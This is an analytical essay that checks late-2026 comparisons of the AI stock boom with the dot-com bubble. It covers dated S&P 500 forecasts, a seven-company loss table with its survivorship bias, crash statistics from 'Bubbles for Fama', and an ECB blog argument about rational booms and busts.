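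The October records also rule out the simplest version of the comparison with 2000, in which the whole market had passed its peak before the July fall. The Nasdaq's best rally in the summer of 2000 still left it 16% below its high. Bears could instead date the peak to October 2026, but the Nasdaq fell only 12% in the eight weeks after 6 October, compared with 37% in less than 11 weeks after its March 2000 peak. The comparison is also impossible to refute if bears can move the peak each time the market sets a record.

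Chip shares followed 2000 more closely. At the end of June, Prof G Media matched the SOX chip index with February 2000. This was the most successful of the price comparisons, because the index had peaked only a week earlier.

The comparison with 1996 matched events well for about ten weeks. Technology shares recovered in 1996 while memory prices kept falling, and in August and September 2026 the broad indexes rose without a full recovery in chip shares. But the next large fall in the 1990s did not start until late January 1997. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was already 2% below its level of 30 July, and the SOX was roughly 15% below its level at the end of July.

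### Forecasts with a number and a date

Dated forecasts are easier to check than historical parallels. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reported two from late June. Capital Economics, a London research firm, thought the bubble was close to bursting but expected a last surge first. It forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,250 and 2027 at 6,500. JPMorgan raised its year-end target to 7,800. A month later, CJ Brott expected the index to move gradually back towards 7,845 by the end of the year, a target he took from Wall Street strategists.

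| Forecast for the S&P 500 | Deadline | Change needed from 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: 7,800 | End of 2026 | +6.9% |
| CJ Brott: towards 7,845 | End of 2026 | +7.5% |
| Capital Economics: 8,250 | End of 2026 | +13.1% |
| Capital Economics: 6,500 | End of 2027 | −10.9% |
| Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs: 8,700 | 2027 | +19.2% |

None of these deadlines had passed, so the scores are provisional. After 4 December the year had 18 trading days left. If the index's volatility is 20% a year, and a year has 252 trading days, its typical move over that time is:

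20% × √(18 ÷ 252) ≈ 5%

JPMorgan and Brott could still be right if December is strong. Capital Economics' forecast of 8,250 was very probably wrong, because reaching it would require a rise more than twice the typical size.

Capital Economics correctly forecast that the S&P 500 would rise and then fall, but the rise, about 6% from late June to early October, was half as large as it predicted, and the fall came sooner, before 2027. In November the firm's Joe Maher expected the technology-led selling to continue, Zhao reported. Its forecast of 6,500 for the end of 2027 could still prove right. James Reilly, another of its economists, had warned in June that the stock market would be in big trouble if chipmakers struggled too. Chipmakers then had their worst month since 2008, but within ten weeks the S&P 500 was at a record.

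The S&P 500 came within two points of Brott's target of 7,845 on 6 October, when it touched 7,843 during trading, according to the German report *S&P 500 erreicht neues Allzeithoch* (2026). His reasoning was less accurate. He expected the recovery to come from good results at the hyperscalers, progress on Iran and unchanged interest rates, but the Federal Reserve raised them. JPMorgan had also assumed no rate rise in 2026. The most accurate part of its forecast was its warning that crowded AI shares faced a high risk of a sudden crash.

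So far, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than all three year-end targets. The S&P 500 stood near 7,370 when Capital Economics and JPMorgan published theirs, and on 4 December it was within 1% of that level.

### Mackintosh's list of seven companies

By late November the comparison with 2000 had become popular again. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* column of 22 November, looked at seven technology companies that were already big names in the dot-com years. It compared how far each company's shares had fallen from their high by the end of 2000 with how far they had fallen by late November 2026.

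| | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average of the seven | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost identical, and Mackintosh thought it would be hard to tell from these losses alone in which year a bubble had burst. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, almost 15% from its high by the end of 2000 and 12% in 2026. In both years investors moved money into duller shares. Utilities and makers of household goods rose more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares gained 24% between late April and November 2026.

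The list includes only companies that survived, which makes 2000 look milder than it was. Pets.com, for example, went out of business that November, so it is not on the list. Adding three companies that lost everything to the seven listed would raise the average loss for 2000 from 52% to about 66%. The same correction is not yet possible for 2026 because nobody knows which of today's companies will fail.

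The choice of companies also affects the 2026 column. Five of the seven make chips or data storage, the hardest-hit part of the market. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are missing, though they pay for much of the AI boom and, by Baker's figures, held up well in the worst week for chips. A list of the companies at the centre of the boom would probably show a smaller average loss, though it would also need to include CoreWeave, which had lost 56.6% in a year by early November.

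A loss measured from the high also doesn't show how much the price had risen beforehand. Intel's shares had more than tripled between January and June 2026, so even after falling 64% they were probably about 30% above their price at the start of the year.

Even a perfect match between the two columns could not show what comes next. Someone who bought Cisco at the end of 2000, after it had halved, still lost about three-quarters of their money by October 2002. The main difference Mackintosh identified is that the dot-com bust led to a recession, which weakened other industries and contributed to another deep sell-off in 2001. No recession was visible in early December 2026. Unemployment was 4%, its lowest since January 2025, and manufacturing had grown for 11 months in a row. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, but one weak month is not enough to establish a recession.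 In March 2000, though, the recession was still a year away, so not seeing one in the first months of a fall is only mildly reassuring.

### How often booms end in a crash

All these comparisons rely on a single boom. Researchers can learn more by studying many booms, including those that people have forgotten because nothing dramatic followed. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examines many booms in response to Eugene Fama, a Nobel prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance.

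"Bubbles for Fama" searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. It defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the two years after a boom first met these conditions. Of the 40 booms it found, 21 were followed by a crash.

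The short window matters for anyone who quotes Greenspan because, as Greenwood and his co-authors point out, it means a researcher who called a bubble in 1996 can't claim success in 2000.

They then repeated the count with lower and higher thresholds, and with industries in other countries:

| Minimum rise in two years, both in total and above the market | American booms | Share that crashed | Booms abroad | Share that crashed |
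|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

An American industry chosen at random had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period, so the risk was nearly four times as high after prices doubled. But Fama was right about average returns. After the 40 booms, shares gained 7% on average in the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market, because large gains in some industries offset the crashes in others. Health-care shares, for example, doubled by April 1978 and rose another 70% in the next two years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average.

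The SOX would have qualified as a boom in June 2026. It rose about 155% in two years, from near 5,500 in mid-2024 to near 14,000, while the S&P 500 rose about 35%. The difference of about 120 percentage points puts the SOX between the rows for 100% and 125%, where American industries crashed 53% and 76% of the time.

Whether the SOX has already crashed depends on how one measures. On 24 November it closed 40% below its June record, right at the threshold for a crash. But Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns, and on 1 December the index was only about 30% below its level at the end of June. The industries they studied also include smaller firms, while the SOX covers just 30 companies. Their two-year window runs until 2028, so the answer could still become clearer.

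The study also compared booms that crashed with those that did not. Crashes were more common when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had sped up, when newer companies had risen most and when many companies had issued new shares. The SOX clearly showed the first two by July 2026. Sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data, though it helped somewhat abroad. This weakens the bulls' best evidence, which was the rapid growth in chipmakers' sales. Profits could still matter, since the study tested sales growth but not profits.

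The 40 booms are also a smaller sample than their number implies, because the 21 crashes fall into only about eight periods. Five date from 1999 and 2000, and four from 1928 and 1929. The percentages for the largest booms are especially uncertain, because the 80% figure represents only 12 of 15 cases. Still, the foreign data show the same pattern, and eight periods are better evidence than one. Together, these data suggest that in June 2026 a crash in chip shares within two years was somewhat more likely than not.

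### The European Central Bank economists' argument

In August, while American shares were recovering, five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) used theory to reach a gloomier conclusion. On 17 August, *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) presented their work as new research warning of a severe correction with or without a bubble. The work, *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), is a post on the bank's blog that gives the economists' own views. They applied existing theories of technological booms to AI, without estimating the chance of a crash from data, and then used figures on shareholdings to work out who in the euro area would lose money in one.

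One of those theories, by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, explains how a boom and bust can happen even if every investor is rational. Uncertainty about a new technology raises share prices at first. In the example that explained Raedler's warning, a share was worth 125 when investors expected its payments to grow by 4% a year. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share could be worth 83 or 250, an average of 167. That is a third more than before, although average growth is still 4%, because faster growth adds much more value than slower growth removes.

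While the technology is a small part of the economy, investors can protect themselves by owning many other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would hurt almost everything they own, so they demand a higher risk premium. If the premium in the example rises from 3% to 4%, the two possible values fall to 71 and 167, and their average to 119. The share loses 29% of its value even though nothing has gone wrong with the technology. Payments would have to be 40% higher to make up for this.

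In the other, more familiar theory, overconfident investors push prices too high, and prices fall sharply when their confidence fades. Prices fall under both theories, so Andersson and colleagues concluded that a correction was likely.

The rational theory explains how prices could fall without a bubble, but it does not show that they must fall. According to the post itself, profits might grow fast enough to outweigh the higher premium. Randall was more definite than the economists, writing that the change would almost certainly bring prices down. The economists' historical examples, including railways, radio and the internet, are also famous busts. Choosing them creates the opposite bias to choosing the four Nasdaq falls that ended well. *Bubbles for Fama* helps correct for this because it includes 19 booms that did not end in a crash.

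The November slump is weak support for the argument, because the post said the timing of a fall was unknowable. It also said prices could go much higher first, and could even be higher after a correction than they were in August. Its warning about the effects of a fall is easier to check. It said governments and central banks would have less room to help than after the dot-com crash, when the Fed cut rates steeply. On 4 December 2026, after a month of heavy losses in AI shares, investors saw a 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates the following week.
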